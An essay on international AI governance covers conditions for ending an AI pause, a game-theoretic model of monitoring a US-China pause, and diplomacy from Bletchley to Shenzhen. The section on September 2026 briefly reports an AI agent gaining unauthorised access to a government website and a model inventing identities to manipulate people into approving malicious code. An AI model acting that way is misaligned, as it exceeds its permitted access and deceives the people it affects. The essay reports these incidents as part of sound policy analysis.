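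The guidelines that governments had ready before Chernobyl are good evidence for this approach. The HFC amendment, which Chatham House uses as its example, is weaker evidence. The United States and its partners had drafted it years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016, but the negotiations took seven years, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Governments had a draft throughout and still had to agree on who would cut first and by how much. The final deal lets some developing countries wait until 2028 to freeze their use of HFCs.

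Chatham House suggests that governments could draft the text in calm conditions and leave enforcement, the division of costs and limits on sovereignty for later. This makes the draft easier to finish, but the same subjects held up the pandemic annex and weakened the plan after Fukushima. Governments could end up agreeing on everything except the terms they are most likely to refuse. The draft may also not suit the crisis that occurs, which is presumably why Chatham House wants parts that governments can rearrange. It accepts that using any such text would still depend on political will at the time.

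### Conditions for ending a pause

An agreement to stop or slow a technology has to specify when the restriction ends. Finke examined eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none includes a test for deciding whether the problem has been solved. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, and compares several conditions for raising the limit. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom and have worked before. No option meets all four standards:

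- **Expert approval:** A council of scientists could judge when development is safe. It could consider all the evidence, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter or how much risk to accept.
- **A technical test:** Governments could require an AI system that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke cites a company's test in which no one succeeded on all ten tasks in 3,000 hours of paid attempts. When anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days.
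- **No serious incidents:** This is fairly easy to check. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and a quiet period under the limit says little about what would happen without it.
- **A joint project:** Governments could raise the limit once they were developing advanced AI together. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in place by staying out.

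Finke recommends limiting AI for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. This reverses the order used for ozone, where governments began with research and set limits later. Finke argues that the restriction has to come first because AI develops much faster than ozone loss did.

If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they can either agree to extend the limit for two more years or let it end. This leaves much of the power with the party that most wants to resume, because it can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Requiring agreement to end the limit would shift that power to the most cautious party and might discourage others from joining.

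Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a rival outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. The fastest-built large AI data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the rival was ready. But a short notice period gives the remaining members less time to react when one of them leaves. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties with fairly long notice periods.

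### How long could an AI pause hold?

Secret cheating may give the other parties even less warning than a formal withdrawal. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen by 2019. Governments could still limit the damage after several years of rising emissions because ozone loss is gradual, but a breach of an AI agreement might become decisive within months.

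*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, partly to test a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause advanced AI development from 2035 to 2040. In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding computing power.

If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. As a simplified example, suppose the gap is 60 points, and each month the follower closes 2 points through research plus 13 percent of the remaining gap. It starts at nearly 10 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months if sustained. By the time the gap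 is 30 points, the follower is closing only about 6 points a month, so catching up takes about a year.

#### The temptation to cheat

In Gan's model, a country gets 1 for surviving and another 4 for full control of the technology, or another 2 if it shares control equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from its payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the gains is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one continues and 40 percent if both do.

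- **Cooperation (*C*):** both pause, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- **Breakout (*T*):** one secretly continues and its rival doesn't respond in time, so the cheater gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- **Race (*R*):** both continue, so each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- **Waiting (*S*):** a country stays paused while its rival breaks out, and gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

All these values are assumptions, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The dates below are therefore illustrations, not forecasts.

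Each country prefers cooperation to a race but would do even better by cheating successfully. If its rival catches it in time, the rival resumes development and both end up in a race. The rival's threat to resume is credible because it does better in a race (a payoff of 1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect an ongoing breach. Let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that inspectors miss the breach throughout the window is *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is about 2.718. Cheating does not pay if

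*C* ≥ *e*^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) × *R*.

Rearranging this gives the minimum amount of monitoring:

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

The temptation to break out, *ξ* (xi), is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a 12-month window, the monitoring rate must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. Inspectors would then have only a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time. That is enough to deter a country that maximises its expected payoff, because it would lose so much if caught. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success.

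#### What the countries will pay

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Let *η* (eta) be the cost to each country of one unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. Each will pay no more than it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η* = 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

An agreement is possible only if the minimum needed for deterrence is no higher than this ceiling. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

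The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can do its research faster. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the follower could close it sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
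|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from avoiding a race. By month 24, each would get 0.70 from the agreement and 1.0 from racing.

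If monitoring cost half as much, the window would need to be only about 3.4 months, and cooperation would last through month 31.8. The pause in this example is due to end after 36 months, so a follower that began cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader resumed on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

#### How to slow the clock

Based on the model, negotiators could require faster detection as the pause goes on. A fixed detection deadline would not be enough, because detecting a breach after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. Negotiators could also plan how to resume development, because each month of delay in responding shortens the window. In Gan's example, a two-month delay ends cooperation at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

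Limiting new chips should also make cooperation last longer, because faster growth in computing power shortens it. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would again end at month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which extends it to month 25.5.

The agreement is harder to maintain if the countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement could not start. Equal states may find it easier to accept the same limits, but each has less time to respond if the other cheats.

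Gan leaves out some important difficulties. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and the model omits the risk that they will reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main obstacle to arms control. Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the main example, the leader could wait out the full 36 months and still reach the most advanced level of AI first. If only that final level matters, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

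The assumed risk of catastrophe also affects when an agreement can begin. Gan models a case where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would prefer to stay paused, because joining the race would be too dangerous. Its threat to resume would not be credible, so monitoring could not deter the follower from cheating. After about six months, safety research would have lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible. At the original cost of monitoring, cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

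## Is there a window for international AI rules, and what could close it?

Gan's model assumes that two rival powers have already agreed to pause. The United States and China have promised only to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Even that took almost four years, during which governments' interest in AI's dangers rose, faded and returned.

### From ChatGPT to Paris

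OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release showed politicians how capable language models had become, though it caused no disaster. Leicht (2024) recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that groups worried about advanced AI saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it.

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration warning that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised more research and meetings but did not limit what anyone could build. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models, and several other countries followed. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI.

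This period produced one binding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union soon signed. The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and it leaves governments much choice in how to apply it to private companies.

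The hosts of the February 2025 Paris summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action", and France used it to announce large investments. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to, and both also dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year.

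The United Nations moved more slowly but included more countries. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss it. Neither deals with military uses of AI, and neither can make binding rules.

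The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. That summer's summits did little to bring the leading AI powers together, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### The alarm of September 2026

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, describes how concern returned after several incidents and a resignation. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. In August, the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Then Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined Elon Musk in calling for stricter regulation.

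President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each government suspected that restraint was a trick to benefit the other, much as the American and Soviet governments had in 1946.

Even so, fear of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The day before the visit began, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible.

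Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks that month. This was the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the visit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. Both lists included a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

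The two texts are nearly identical, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces, uses "AI" throughout. The list also records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

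Neither government has explained much about how the channel will work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

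These gaps matter less if the channel works like the 1963 hotline, which leaders could use whenever they thought it necessary, than if it is supposed to work like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. A channel like the convention would need criteria for which AI incidents to report, and the United States and China have not published any.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Beforehand, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on his speech, quotes him as saying they also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

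Other events that week divided the countries. On 16 November, the American government further restricted China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The ministry's spokeswoman replied that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups in AI, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

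In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he told the assembled leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

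The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a broad version, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and a narrower one, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

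Under the narrower version, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The broader version might rule that out, depending on what counts as involvement. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention a military understanding. China may well have agreed to one, since an understanding would fit what Xi said, but the public evidence for its terms comes mainly from one American official.

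| Date | Step | Form | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Joint text, not binding | Research and further meetings |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Human rights duties, with defence left out |
| August 2025 | UN panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Expert advice and discussion |
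| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Separate published statements | Talks and a way to communicate |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military decisions | Description by an American official | Some human involvement, undefined |

The two governments chose steps that required them to give up very little. No government wants software to start a major war on its own, and a warning channel would help either side in an emergency. The hotline was a similarly easy step, and a substantive treaty on nuclear tests soon followed. But negotiators had been working on that treaty for five years, and the United States and China have no comparable draft on AI.

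### The three streams in late 2026

By late 2026, politicians and the public widely recognised that advanced AI could be dangerous, but governments disagreed about which danger mattered most. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, while Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. These problems require different agreements, because fear of losing control gives both countries a reason to slow down, while fear of the other country's models is a reason to stay ahead.

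Proposals are ready for small steps but not large ones. Governments know how to run a hotline and could start exchanging test methods fairly soon. Researchers have drafted proposals to limit computing power, but officials from the two countries have not spent years revising them together, as Kingdon's account would require. Nobody has settled how to check compliance without exposing military and commercial secrets.

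The politics favoured dialogue but not binding limits. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and got on well in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought the two sides might prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. Republican losses in the midterm elections also gave Trump a reason to want a trade deal that helped farmers. A farm deal would not bring an AI treaty much closer, though it might help keep the leaders talking.

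The governments also prefer different forums. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, with US-China talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States has opposed global regulation and prefers to deal directly with China or with a chosen group of partners.

A window was therefore open for information-sharing and crisis communication, but not for binding limits on AI development. The problem was visible, but political support for limits and a jointly prepared text were missing. An assassination attempt at a summit, a war or a much worse AI incident could change the politics quickly, but nobody could draft a joint text as quickly.

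### The case for agreeing now

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The tools would let governments slow development later without committing them to it now. This option would be valuable because the tools would take time to build and governments might need them at short notice.

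*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, makes a broader argument for early work. It says the hardest questions can't all wait until more advanced AI can help answer them, because some problems will arrive before that help does and some opportunities will disappear first. For example, countries might agree today to share the gains from AI because none can be sure of winning, but once one of them has won, it will have much less reason to share.

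Young's veil of uncertainty applies here too, but it is already fairly thin. American officials know that their country has far more computing power than China, so they can guess who would gain from a common limit. They could also overestimate how long that lead will last, as Baruch's team did in 1946. A leading country that makes this mistake undervalues an early agreement and is less likely to accept one.

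Early actions could also set precedents, as national laws on Moon mining did. If armies or companies get used to working without limits on AI, later rules will probably have to accommodate them.

### Why Leicht would stop trying for a treaty in advance

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that meaningful agreement before advanced AI arrives is nearly impossible. The first obstacle is a lack of incentives. The United States can regulate its own companies without anyone's permission and wants little from other countries on AI. A plan led by China would make American officials suspicious of everyone who joined. Countries such as Britain and France have less leverage, and the leading powers may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

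Governments also disagree about how important AI will be. Leicht's evidence is the response to an American plan that divided countries into three groups by how freely they could buy advanced chips. A government that thought AI vital to its security should have fought hard to get into the top group, but most hardly reacted.

Governments' views will also keep changing during the talks. The European Union's AI Act began as a fairly technical product law. When AI became a major political issue, senior politicians took over from the technical advisers, and the law nearly failed because compromises that officials had already reached no longer satisfied the people in charge. Leicht expects the same in any long treaty negotiation. Diplomats might start by discussing fake videos and jobs, only for their governments to decide two years later that the real issue is military power.

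Leicht therefore expects agreements to be narrow and to follow events, such as a serious attack that used AI or an arms race that had become too expensive. The model is the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States, China, Russia and European powers worked together on a single danger. Such reactive agreements can be slow. The Iran deal came 13 years after the public learned of the country's secret enrichment plant, and the United States abandoned it three years later.

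The 2024 essay adds that pushing for rules too early can do damage. After ChatGPT, campaigners asked for rules against abilities that models did not yet have. The costs of such rules would be immediate, while any benefits were years away and hard to see. Some advocates had also emphasised the risk that AI would help people make biological weapons, and they lost credibility when early tests found little danger. Meanwhile, their opponents learned to work together.

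Leicht thought governments should have used that window to build expert institutions, such as the safety institutes, which would have credibility when the next window opened. The institutes survived, but new governments renamed them and changed their priorities, so institutions were less secure than this advice suggests. They were still easier to create than binding rules.

Leicht accepts that the argument is also weaker if AI suddenly becomes much more dangerous, with no smaller disasters to serve as warnings. A plan to react to the first serious harm works only if governments are still able to act afterward.

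The September channel is partial evidence against Leicht's view, because two rivals agreed on something before a catastrophe. But it was narrow, arranged between leaders, and a response to public alarm, which is close to what Leicht predicted.

### Preparing for a crisis

Chesterman, a legal scholar, agrees that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and cites the creation of the United Nations after the Second World War. Even if he is right, people can prepare before a crisis. Chatham House wants governments to draft treaty texts they can adapt to whatever crisis occurs. Leicht recommends keeping proposals "in the drawer", divided into parts that leaders can accept separately.

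They differ mainly over who will use the drafts. Chatham House would rely on existing international bodies where possible. Leicht imagines presidents and a few advisers improvising in the middle of the night, so the drafts must be short enough for tired people to understand. Leicht would also spend more time informing countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, because an uninformed government is hard to bring into a fast negotiation.

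Preparing for a later window is compatible with seeking agreement now, since the same draft could serve either purpose. But the two approaches compete for the time of a small number of experts, and a draft for immediate use would probably be less ambitious than one written for a time when people are frightened.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in November he set out proposed American legislation in a second essay. The law would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

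If AI speeds up the development of better AI, several generations could appear before anyone has tested the first. A wait between generations would give evaluators time to find problems while people could still fix them.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies shaping rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one. But even if the plan favours large companies, it could also protect the public.

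The plan's greater difficulty is China. Amodei argued that pacing AI would need cooperation between the United States and China, but also that others should prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should help the United States keep its lead.

If China did not cooperate, the waits could use up the American lead of about seven months. If the United States waited 90 days while China kept its pace, the lead would shrink to about four months, and after a third wait China would be ahead. The lead would shrink less if China relied heavily on learning from American models. The United States could probably stay ahead through one or two waits alone, but not under a permanent system of them.

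### If AI's effects arrive slowly

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view of the timing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended tasks.

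They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. This could mean repairing software faster or getting better at detecting disease outbreaks. A government can do much of this alone, so resilience does not depend on a policy window opening in several countries at once.

If they are right, negotiators have more time than Amodei fears, and rules about how people use AI may matter more than rules about how companies train it. The argument is weaker for deliberate attacks. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal group can start using a new model the day it is released. Resilience also takes time to build, so even people who expect slow effects have a reason to start early.

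### Does AI leave less time than earlier technologies?

Dasdan (2026) argues in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI is a harder case than those where arms control succeeded. Dasdan describes a type of trap in which each participant does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Gan's main example is a trap of this type.

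Dasdan compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judges it less favourable on most of them. The paper's index of how severe such traps are also ranks AI above nuclear weapons and climate change. Computer programs have checked the theorems and the index's arithmetic, but the ratings that go into the index are Dasdan's judgments. The theorems apply only if the payoffs have this form. Governments that feared a race enough would face a different problem, as in Gan's high-risk example.

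To help examine the claim about time, the table shows how long governments took to reach some of the agreements in earlier sections, counted from the first use, test, launch or scientific warning.

| Technology | Starting point | Agreement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years |
| CFCs | Scientific warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
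| Spacecraft | First satellite, October 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | 9 years |
| Multiple warheads | First flight tests, August 1968 | No ban before deployment in mid-1970 | Less than 2 years available |
| AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Nearly 4 years, and no treaty between them |

By this measure, governments have not been unusually slow with AI. But the top three rows only show how long governments took to act, which doesn't tell us how much time they had. Nobody knows when it would have been too late to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a treaty after 23 years looks timely partly because no nuclear war had happened by then.

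People who think AI leaves less time are comparing those past intervals with a forecast. If AI made technological progress ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, 23 years of change would fit into about 28 months, and the 13 years before the Montreal Protocol into about 16 months. The historical intervals are measured, though from debatable starting dates, while the deadline for AI is conjecture. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would presumably put it much later, and past treaties can't show which forecast is right.

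Multiple warheads are the most useful comparison because the start and end of the window for limiting them are both known. They also show that short windows are not new. Governments missed that window even though both superpowers were already interested in arms talks, which is a bad sign for AI, whose tests happen inside data centres.

The time it takes to agree on a treaty varies. Earlier texts helped negotiators finish the 1963 test ban and the conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident quickly. A short deadline would make an agreement on AI difficult, but a narrow one might still be possible if officials had already drafted it.

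### What could close the window

A decisive lead would remove the leader's reason to bargain. Bessent has already said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead, which treats the lead as a substitute for an agreement. The largest gap observed between the two countries' models since 2023 is 14 months. A much larger gap would be a warning, especially if the leading company also stopped selling access to its best models and used them for its own research. Outside evaluators would then need access to unreleased models to measure the lead.

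If armies came to rely on AI, they would have more to lose from limits on it. When the talks on autonomous weapons ended, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, Russia and the United States were still resisting a commitment to binding rules. Signs of growing reliance would include armies buying drones that a human cannot pilot, or cutting the number of people who must approve an attack. A refusal by the United States and China to define "human involvement" would suggest that their armed forces wanted to keep their options open. A written definition that restricted a weapon either army was planning to buy would be strong evidence against this.

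Hidden development is harder to observe. Governments cannot report incidents they do not know about, and they cannot trust a limit if large computing centres might be running in secret. Signs of hidden development would include fewer published safety tests, less access for outside evaluators and growing numbers of chips that nobody can trace. Restrictions on renting chips abroad slow Chinese developers down, but could also push more of their work into Chinese data centres, where American officials can see less of it.

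A change of leaders could end the talks or improve them. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which is little reassurance for an agreement that has to outlast both of them. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. But Gorbachev's rise made possible arms agreements that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The incident channel would be more likely to survive a change of leaders if it had named staff, written procedures, regular tests and a place in each government's budget.

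Attention could also fade, as it did after Bletchley. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. A joint text on the incident channel or on military decisions would show that the talks were moving beyond parallel announcements. If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue stopped with it, that would show how much the dialogue had depended on trade.
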